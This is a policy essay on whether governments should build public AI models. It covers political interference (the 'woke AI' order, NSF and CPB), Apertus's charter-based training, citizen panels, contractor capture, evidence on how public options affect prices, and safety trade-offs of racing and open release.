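Officials running a public model at a federal agency would have to start with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). In it, President Trump told agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma, and lists systemic racism among the concepts that count as DEI when developers build them into a model.

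The White House Office of Management and Budget explained how to comply in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The guidance repeats both principles but drops the DEI example, and Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) found that it read more like the government's normal treatment of high-risk contracts. Agencies must apply the rules to models they buy. An agency that builds its own model must consider whether to apply them, and the budget office expects it to document how it trained and evaluated the model.

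The agency's engineers might draft an answer that weighs the evidence for several causes. Their director would check it against the order, knowing the president could dismiss a director who got it wrong. If research clearly favoured one explanation, the director would also have to choose between the order's two principles, because a truthful answer would not be even-handed. The agency could change the answer within a day by rewriting the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. After the next election, a new president could revoke the order, and the same model might then give a different answer.

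The Swiss universities behind Apertus have already dealt with such questions. Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles, drawing on national traditions such as neutrality and consensus-building, and trained Apertus separately on controversial subjects. They generated ten answers to each question. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, scored each answer from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the charter, then ranked the best five by comparing them in pairs. The training made Apertus more likely to give answers like those ranked highly.

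This arrangement keeps the president or a minister at a distance, but it leaves much of the judgment to Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The Swiss team checked that Qwen could tell good answers from bad ones, using answers that Qwen itself had made progressively worse. That is a reasonable test of quality, but it does not show whether Qwen's judgments are fair to both sides of a Swiss political argument.

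The public had a small role in the charter. The team asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each of its articles, and on average 97.3% of those who took a side agreed. Few people would object to articles about accuracy or courtesy, and the survey did not ask how chatbots should answer any particular political question. The team plans to let more people take part in the charter.

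American voters could at least punish a president for the output of the agency's model. Swiss voters can't punish a group of researchers that way, but they can read the charter, the survey results and the training method. Another university could also repeat the work with a different charter and judge.

### Political interference

When President Trump signed the order, he said Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order says the government should hesitate to regulate how private models behave, but a public model would lack that protection because it would belong to the government.

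NSF's recent history shows how much a president can do to a science agency without a new law. *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit* (Zhang, 2026) cites a figure of more than 1,700 NSF grants terminated since Trump returned to office. *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (FedScoop, 2026) includes messages from May 2025 in which Zachary Terrell, who was working at NSF with the government's cost-cutting team, wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of misinformation grants to terminate. He also used a list from the Florida governor's office.

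Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told Congress in July 2026 that the White House was not involved in which proposals NSF funds. After the messages came out, a White House spokesperson said Kratsios had been speaking only for his own office. The campaign group Democracy Forward obtained the messages under the Freedom of Information Act, but they became public 17 months after Terrell wrote them. A public model could give millions of answers in that time. The list also concerned misinformation, and a model has to judge what counts as misinformation every day.

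NSF has also lost most of the people who might have resisted. Its last confirmed director resigned in April 2025, and the acting director leaves at the end of this year. In April 2026 the president fired all 22 members of the National Science Board, which helps guide the agency and approves its largest awards, according to CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation*. Members normally serve staggered six-year terms. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, partly blames Congress's 2012 decision to stop requiring Senate confirmation for the board. But confirmation mainly limits whom a president can appoint next, and it may not have protected the board, since TVA's directors had Senate confirmation and lost their jobs anyway.

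Congress has defended NSF's budget better than it has defended the agency's leadership. The president asked for $3.9 billion for 2026, a 57% cut, and Congress provided more than twice as much. For 2027 he has requested a 54% cut, under which NSF would make 2,900 competitive awards, compared with 7,400 in 2025, and even AI research would lose 32% of its money (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*). The House Appropriations Committee voted in May for a 20% cut (AERA, 2026, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF*), and the Senate's draft has no cut. Congress has also rescued individual programmes, including an ocean research network (Mulkey, 2026, *One federal research network got a reprieve. Others may not*). But NSF held back $1.4 billion over the past year, which shows that money approved by Congress may not be distributed.

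In July 2025, at the president's request, Congress took back $1.07 billion it had already approved for the next two years of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), according to Poynter's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting to close after Congress pulls funding* (2025). CPB's board voted in January 2026 to dissolve the organization rather than keep it as a shell, according to MPR News' *Corporation for Public Broadcasting votes itself out of existence* (2026). CPB is probably the closest American precedent for a public model, because it funded programs that millions of people watched and heard. Its opponents said that public broadcasters were biased, and somebody will make the same complaint about any model that discusses politics.

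Most of this evidence comes from one presidency, and another president might leave a public model alone. But an institution that has to train a new model every year for decades would need to survive presidents who interfere.

### A stronger executive and more surveillance

A president might also find a public model too useful to damage. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, uses a formal model to study governments that automate administrative decisions. Officials add written rules and checks that show when the AI departs from the law, so that its decisions are legally defensible. This improves oversight at first, but later governments can learn exactly which decisions will pass the checks and use the system for their own ends while appearing to act lawfully. By then, it may be hard to do without the AI. The result is theoretical, and it applies to private models that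 governments buy as well as to public ones.

Surveillance is a more specific risk of a public service. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and immigration problems. If a company holds those conversations, investigators generally need a subpoena or a warrant, and the company can fight it in court. If a federal agency holds them, the Privacy Act lets it give records to a law enforcement agency for a lawful investigation when that agency's head asks in writing. Deleting conversations immediately would be safest, but then the service could not collect the user feedback that Sitaraman and Pascal want public developers to share.

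Even without a public model, the government could buy a private one for surveillance. But a company can turn down the contract, while an agency head who refused to let a public model be used that way could be fired the next day.

### Capture by contractors

Putting a contractor between politicians and the model offers some protection. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) tells officials how to apply the "woke AI" rules to the department's purchases. It leaves out the contracts under which universities and companies run the department's laboratories, because the rules are difficult to apply to research. A model built at Oak Ridge would therefore face fewer restrictions, for now, than one the department bought. The department has promised further guidance, which could extend the rules to the laboratory contracts.

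Contractors have their own interests and can be hard to replace. The University of California ran the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos by itself from 1943 until 2006. After a series of security and management failures, the Energy Department gave the contract to a partnership that year and to a different one in 2018, but the university was a member of both. A public AI laboratory might depend even more on its contractor, since so few organisations know how to train a large model.

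A public body also loses control if it can't see what its contractor is doing. The budget office requires agencies to ask sellers of language models for a usage policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a way to send feedback. It advises them not to demand the weights where possible. These terms may be adequate for buying an office assistant, but they would not let a public owner check how a company had trained the public's model. Such checks matter for projects such as Genesis-Science-1, in which Arcee does the training.

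Boards can also defer too much to their managers. WPLN News describes TVA's board as the utility's main regulator, but says it has not challenged major decisions in recent years and has repeatedly let the chief executive decide on new gas plants. NSF made a similar mistake when it granted the contractor running its network commercial rights that nobody else had reviewed.

A contract can prevent some of this. The government could own the weights, training code and records from the start, and employ enough engineers to judge the contractor's work. It could also require the contractor to hand everything to a successor. The Energy Department already tells its officials to stop sellers from training commercial products on government data without permission.

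### What might protect a public model

The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank that supports public options, concedes in *The Public Options Tool Kit* (2026) that a corrupt administration can use such services to enrich itself between elections. It calls for forms of accountability that outlast any one government. Supporters of public AI have suggested several, some with much stronger evidence than others.

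Multi-year funding helps with planning, but the Corporation for Public Broadcasting had it and still lost it all within weeks once the president and a majority in Congress agreed to cut it. Income from users is safer. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which earns its money from electricity customers, has kept running through every budget dispute, though that income did not protect its directors from being fired.

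Independent boards are now much weaker in the United States. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission without good cause. *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, an analysis by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the Court left the limits of its ruling unclear. On the same day, the Court let a Federal Reserve governor keep her job while her case continued. Chief Justice Roberts justified the exception for the Federal Reserve by the country's tradition of protecting central banks from politics (quoted in Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*), but a new AI agency would have no such tradition to rely on.

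A chartered nonprofit like CPB has a better chance of staying outside the president's control because it is not part of the executive branch. If it also earned its own income, as TVA does, Congress would find it harder to cripple it by cutting its funding. But fees would exclude some of the people a public option is meant to serve. Shielding the laboratory from politicians also makes it harder for voters to correct, and with enough shielding it would no longer be publicly governed in any useful sense.

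Fully open release has the strongest evidence behind it, though its protection is limited. Once people have downloaded the weights, data and code, no later government can delete or secretly alter their copies. Apertus shows that a public consortium can publish all of these. However, old copies soon become outdated, and releasing the weights gives up most control over who uses the model and for what. *Who Can Say No?* points out that there is then no company in which to place a supervisor. Open release also doesn't protect people who use the official chatbot, because its operator can still change the system prompt.

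#### Citizen panels

Citizen panels could decide how the model behaves, and researchers have tried this once with a serious model. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic and a nonprofit partner asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants submitted 275 statements. The researchers sorted voters into groups with similar opinions and scored each statement by multiplying the shares of each group that agreed with it. The average score was 0.64, and a statement effectively needed about 0.72 to be included. The researchers then trained a model on the resulting rules. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), it performed as well as or better than the model trained on Anthropic's own principles.

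Public input doesn't have to make a model worse, but the scoring removes the statements that divide people. If 95% of one group and 30% of another supported a statement, it would score 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29, and be removed. The method can establish that most people want honest answers, but it would provide little guidance on systemic racism and the wealth gap.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to handle disputes over a model's rules, using Denmark as its example. Citizens and a deliberative body would mark each rule as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A rule would count as contested only if people still disagreed after informed discussion, the disagreement was between social groups rather than individuals, and it was about values rather than facts. For contested rules, the constitution would record the minority's version beside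 the majority's. The model could present both, use the majority's by default or hand the question to a human.

Beltoft and colleagues have tested this only in a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable even when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the deliberative body acted in good faith. A government that wanted to control the model could try to fill that body with its own supporters, so this condition might well fail.

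Drawing members by lot makes this harder. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, propose that panels chosen this way work through hard cases, such as a legal dispute, so that officials can compare a model's reasoning with the public's. They accept that the public is sometimes wrong and that there is no single public view on subjects like abortion, so a model should represent the competing arguments fairly. Expert committees would write the cases and a commission would oversee them. The commission's members would be legally protected from dismissal, as members of the US Sentencing Commission are. But the Sentencing Commission belongs to the judicial branch, while Frazier and Reddie would place theirs inside an executive agency, where the protection might not survive the *Slaughter* ruling.

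The people who run a panel keep a lot of power even when a fair lottery chooses its members. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this the major weakness of citizens' assemblies, because sponsors and organisers choose the experts and priorities, and members tend to accept the question as given. A panel also needs the authority to make the laboratory follow its decisions. None of these American or Danish plans has yet given citizens that authority over a working public model.

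#### Several public providers

Control of any one public provider would be less valuable if there were others. *Who Can Say No?* recommends a similar arrangement for AI governance in general, with several partly independent centres that watch one another. The evidence is indirect but encouraging. Neural network research survived largely because scientists rejected by one funder could go to another.

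The main drawback of having several public laboratories is the cost. Keeping each one within a year of the leaders would take an estimated $1.5 billion to $11 billion a year, and few governments would fund two. It would be much cheaper for several institutions to share one fully open base model, with each doing its own post-training and running its own service. Someone who distrusted the federal version's answer about the wealth gap could then ask a state's or university's version the same question.

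## Whether a public model would check private power

Advocates want a public model partly to serve its users and partly for its effect on companies. Schneier and Sanders expect companies to charge less and behave better once customers can go elsewhere. Even with few customers, a public model could restrain companies by showing regulators what AI costs to build and run, or by letting researchers do experiments that companies forbid.

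### How it could restrain companies

A public model would limit what companies could charge for private models, but the limit would rise as the public model fell behind in quality. Suppose a city could do its paperwork with a public model for $2 million a year, but its staff would lose $3 million worth of time correcting mistakes that a private model would not make. The city would then pay up to $5 million for the private model. If the public model fell further behind and the lost time grew to $10 million, the company could charge up to $12 million. Even a very cheap public model could therefore have almost no effect on private prices.

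A public model also has to compete with the open-weight models that companies already give away. If it is worse than those at a customer's task, it gives the customer no new bargaining power. In programming, where customers pay a lot and models improve quickly, a public model would have to stay within months of the frontier. Apertus is already close enough to the frontier in translating official documents for a Swiss canton to use it. A public service can't undercut the chatbots that many people use for free, but it could attract some of those people with better privacy, which would put pressure on companies to treat users' data better.

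Governments and small firms could keep a public model as a fallback in case a private company raised its prices, cut them off or went bankrupt. The public model could be a year or two behind the best private models, as long as it could do the essential work. But customers would have to test it beforehand, and the service would need enough spare chips to serve every customer at short notice.

Regulators usually know much less than a company about what is expensive or technically possible, so they could use a public laboratory for comparison. If the laboratory kept every version of its model for auditors at little cost, a company could hardly claim that doing so was impractical. An older public model would be good enough for many such comparisons, but not for judging the cost of the largest training runs or the risks of the newest abilities.

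Researchers could use a public model for work that companies restrict. Tan and colleagues point out, for example, that OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to develop competing models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, already lets scientists examine and alter the internal workings of open-weight models without buying chips. Small models are enough for much of this research, but researchers can't study a risk that appears only in the most capable models without access to one of them.

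### What happened to private prices elsewhere

No public AI service is big enough yet to affect private prices, so the best evidence comes from other markets, such as internet access, which some American towns sell. *Community-Owned Fiber Networks* (Talbot, Hessekiel and Kehl, 2018) compared the cheapest broadband plans in 27 communities. Averaged over four years, the community-owned network charged less than its private competitors in 23 of them. Private firms also tended to raise their prices after a cheap first year. But this comparison can't show what the private firms would have charged without a public rival.

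To learn whether public competitors check private firms' power, researchers need to follow private prices as those competitors arrive. A Mexican government company sells milk at about a third of the price of private brands. *Should the Government Sell You Goods?* (Jiménez-Hernández and Seira, 2022) tracked household purchases as more than 1,500 new government milk shops opened at different times. The price of private milk fell by 2.4%, and the study found no sign that private suppliers left the market.

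Private pharmacies in Chile raised their prices by 1% after local governments opened nonprofit pharmacies in 146 of the country's 344 counties between 2015 and 2018. *The Economics of the Public Option* (Atal, Cuesta and colleagues, 2022) uses the different opening dates, which depended partly on permit delays, to estimate this effect. The public pharmacies charged about a third of private prices, but they were further away, kept shorter hours and stocked fewer products. They took 4% of private pharmacies' sales. Atal and colleagues think the customers who cared most about price had left, so private pharmacies could charge the others more. Public pharmacies in every county would still cut the country's spending on drugs by 1.6%, according to the published version of the paper.

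Both governments sold a cheap product that was worse or less convenient than the private one, yet private prices moved in opposite directions in the two countries. Scale may be part of the reason. Government milk made up 13% of urban milk sales by value, while each Chilean county got only one government pharmacy. The Chilean result could easily recur in AI. A free but mediocre public chatbot might attract people who would never have paid much, leaving companies with the programmers and businesses that need the best model and will pay more for it.

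LA Care, a public health insurer in Los Angeles, is an example of a cheap and reasonably good public option. In 2018 it became the cheapest plan on the local insurance exchange, and its enrolment there tripled to 74,000. Most of the new customers came from an insurer with a lower quality rating. *Association Between a Capitated, Low-cost, County-Based Public Health Insurance Option* (Teotia, Arnold and Scheffler, 2023) compares private premiums in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California and estimates that premium growth was 4.8 percentage points lower after the change. However, the paper reports nearly the same estimate with a 2017 start date, before LA Care was the cheapest, so the timing doesn't clearly point to LA Care as the cause.

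Colorado's public option relies more on rules. Since 2023, private insurers have had to sell a standard plan called the Colorado Option and meet targets for reducing its price. Two studies disagree about its effect on premiums, though both compare Colorado with the same seven states. *Estimating the Individual Market Premium Impacts of the Colorado Option*, by Murray and Whaley, estimates that it lowered monthly premiums for two of the cheaper plans by $101. *Affordability trade-offs following a public option* (Shermeyer, 2025) found that the benchmark premium rose by $296 in Colorado between 2020 and 2025, compared with $228 in the other states. An insurer that operated in Colorado but in none of those states collapsed in 2023, which may have pushed up Colorado's premiums. Murray and Whaley adjusted for the number of insurers, while Shermeyer warns against treating the simple comparison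 between states as cause and effect.

Officials' power to intervene seems to have mattered more than competition from the new plan. If insurers missed their targets, Colorado could call a public hearing and then set the prices hospitals charged them. The state never held a hearing, but *Analysis of the Colorado Option, pursuant to § 10-16-1310, C.R.S* (Pohl, Lazaro Davadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the possibility of one led insurers and hospitals to agree on lower rates. Researchers at Brown University associate the hearing process with an 11% fall in hospital prices. In AI, a regulator that could intervene and had a public laboratory's cost figures might achieve more than the laboratory could by competing for customers.

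Public competition may also discourage private investment. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, argues that public broadband reduces long-term investment when it pushes prices down. In *Does Public Competition Crowd Out Private Investment?*, Wilson (2025) simulates a ban on new municipal networks in an economic model of the American market. He finds that the networks displace more private fibre than they prompt firms to build, which supports ITIF's argument. Wilson had estimated the opposite in an earlier interview, Pomona College's *Q&A*, so the finding depends a lot on the details of the model. Even on the newer estimate, a ban would cost consumers and cities $27 billion over ten years, while private firms would gain $23 billion.

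### Who uses public models

A public model can't affect prices if hardly anyone uses it. In January 2026, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had about 35 times as many monthly downloads as Ai2's OLMo 3-7B (6 million against 170,000). Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because one company's servers may fetch it repeatedly, while a chatbot with a million users may need only one copy. OLMo is also only partly a public model. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* notes that Ai2 relies on Google and Nvidia for computing and is not under public control. LAION's open versions of CLIP each get 1 million to 2 million monthly downloads, but developers mostly use them as parts of other products.

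A language model needs a lot of work before the public can use it. The larger version of Apertus ran on groups of eight chips when it launched. At $2 per chip-hour, one group would cost about $140,000 a year, excluding staff. Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues, in *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, explain that research institutions usually publish the weights and move on to the next project. The developers of Apertus don't run a full service for businesses and the public. National supercomputing centres are not set up to serve the public around the clock either, according to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025).

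The software that runs a model needs steady funding too. Many people run open models on their own computers with a free program called llama.cpp. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes how the company behind it, ggml.ai, raised start-up money that could not pay for full-time maintenance indefinitely, and then became part of Hugging Face. A government could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and still depend on a private company to maintain the software people use to run it.

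#### The Public AI Inference Utility

The Public AI Inference Utility was set up to provide the missing service. Joshua Tan, who was lead author on the position paper, founded the nonprofit that runs it. The utility opened in September 2025 with Apertus and a model from Singapore, and offers a chatbot for the public and an interface for developers. Communities can help write the standing instructions for their country's version.

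Public AI counted more than 15,000 users in the first week. Two months later, the notes of a volunteers' meeting, *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025), listed 1,534 active users but marked the figure as unreliable. One volunteer said that most people she had talked to had never heard of the service. By June 2026, Jourdan and colleagues were reporting thousands of active users a day. The group includes Tan and employees of Amazon and Intel, which supply the service, so it has an interest in the service's success. Even 10,000 users would be about one for every 100,000 people who use OpenAI's products.

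Public AI's service was cheap to launch. Its *Behind the scenes* (2026) describes a plan for 24 chips in Zurich, which would use about $124,000 of Amazon computing credits over three months and serve around 2,500 people at once. The credits lasted much longer than expected. Even at the planned rate, a year would cost about $500,000, which is very little for a government. But the free service depends on donated computing and advertising subsidies, and government contributions are only planned for later. A service that runs on Amazon's credits is in a weak position to restrain Amazon, and advertising could give it some of the incentives that make people distrust private chatbots.

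#### Current AI

Current AI, a nonprofit that calls its goal a "public option" for AI, has far more money. It began at a Paris summit in early 2025 with €100 million from the French government, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and Salesforce also contributed. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports commitments of more than $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. Meeting the target would give Current AI $500 million a year, the bottom of the estimated cost range for producing one model some months behind the leaders.

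Current AI has started by building a product from other people's open components. Its first prototype, Alpha Chat, was built in seven weeks and runs on Apertus, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. Alpha Chat does not present itself as a person or try to prolong conversations. It shows people how much time and energy they have used and lets them delete all their data with one click. Companies could copy these features if customers liked them, so such a product might influence private chatbots even if it ran on an older model. For now it is an experiment, and one of its funders belongs to Google, one of the companies a public option is meant to restrain.

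### Companies that give their models away

Open-weight models from companies already provide much of the downward pressure on prices that advocates hope a public model would. Many of the best, such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, are Chinese, though OpenAI and Nvidia have released some too. Anyone with enough chips can sell access to these models, so a company with a closed model can't charge much extra unless its model is clearly better. Schneier and Sanders say developers of open and Chinese models are only a few months behind the leaders. Apertus is about three years behind, so it adds almost nothing to the pressure on prices.

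Tan and colleagues reply that the companies can stop releasing models, as Meta and Alibaba have partly done. Some companies have good commercial reasons to continue. Meta, for example, sells applications, and cheap models make those more profitable. But those reasons can change, and a government could order all its country's companies to stop at once. Some customers also can't use the available models. South Korea, for instance, dropped Naver from its national AI programme for using a component from Qwen.

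A public model would serve as insurance, worth little while companies kept releasing good open models but a great deal if they stopped. A government could get some of this protection without training a new model every year. It could keep copies of the best open models whose licences can't be revoked, test a service for running them, and employ a team to improve them through post-training. If releases stopped, the team could keep the last good model useful for a while. But if the government then had to build a pretraining team from nothing, it could be left with an ageing model for a year or more, which is a good reason to train at least modest models beforehand.

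Public models have more to offer researchers and regulators today. Apertus and OLMo come with their training data, which companies mostly withhold, so a researcher can trace a model's behaviour back to that data.

### Safety and racing

A public laboratory could pay for safety research that no company expects to profit from, and submit to much closer inspection than companies accept. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute has proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits. Level 1 is limited testing by outsiders, which is roughly what companies allow now, and level 4 would be reliable enough for an international treaty. Tan and colleagues think public AI could make level 3 or 4 the norm. A laboratory that reached either level would give legislators a working example to cite when writing rules for companies.

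Public control does not make a model safe. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because volunteers and poorly funded organisations can't sustain the necessary testing and monitoring. They add that developers make many safety decisions during pretraining. A public laboratory that saved money by starting from a company's model weights would inherit those decisions.

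A public laboratory told to match the leaders would also add a competitor to a race that already gives companies a reason to release models quickly. Its managers might cut tests short when they were behind, especially if politicians had promised voters a national success. Companies might respond by spending more, since Moretti and colleagues found that government research money tends to increase private research. A laboratory that aimed to stay a year behind would put less pressure on the leaders to hurry, but also less pressure on them to lower prices.

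Releasing the weights creates a similar conflict. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and nobody can recall the copies if the model turns out to be good at planning cyberattacks, for example. The closer a public model is to the frontier, the more it can restrain companies and the more harm its release could do. Releasing a model adds little risk if equally capable open-weight models are already available. For a frontier model, it would be safer to start with a hosted service and supervised access for researchers, and publish the weights later. Until then, people would not have their own copies if a government decided to alter the official one.

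A public laboratory would probably make AI safer if it studied advanced models and stayed somewhat behind the frontier, but if it raced to match private labs, it could well make AI more dangerous, even with excellent intentions.

### How to tell whether it works

A government could test whether a public model restrains companies by introducing it in stages, perhaps to some states' agencies before others. Researchers could then compare prices, as they did in Mexico and Chile. Launch publicity and download totals provide very little evidence of any restraint.

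| Possible effect | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower prices or better terms | Companies improve their offers to customers who can use the public service, but not to similar customers who can't | Prices fall equally for everyone, as they would if chips and methods were simply improving |
| A usable fallback | An agency moves important work to the public model within weeks, or gets a cheaper contract by threatening to | Agencies try the public model but never rely on it |
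| A yardstick for regulators | A regulator uses the laboratory's costs or tests to set a rule that companies must follow | Companies persuade courts that the public model is too old to be a fair comparison |
| Research that companies restrict | Researchers find a flaw in the public model, and companies then fix the same flaw in theirs | The findings do not apply to the leading models |
| Safer development | The laboratory delays a release after a failed test and keeps its funding | The laboratory shortens its tests to match a rival's release date |
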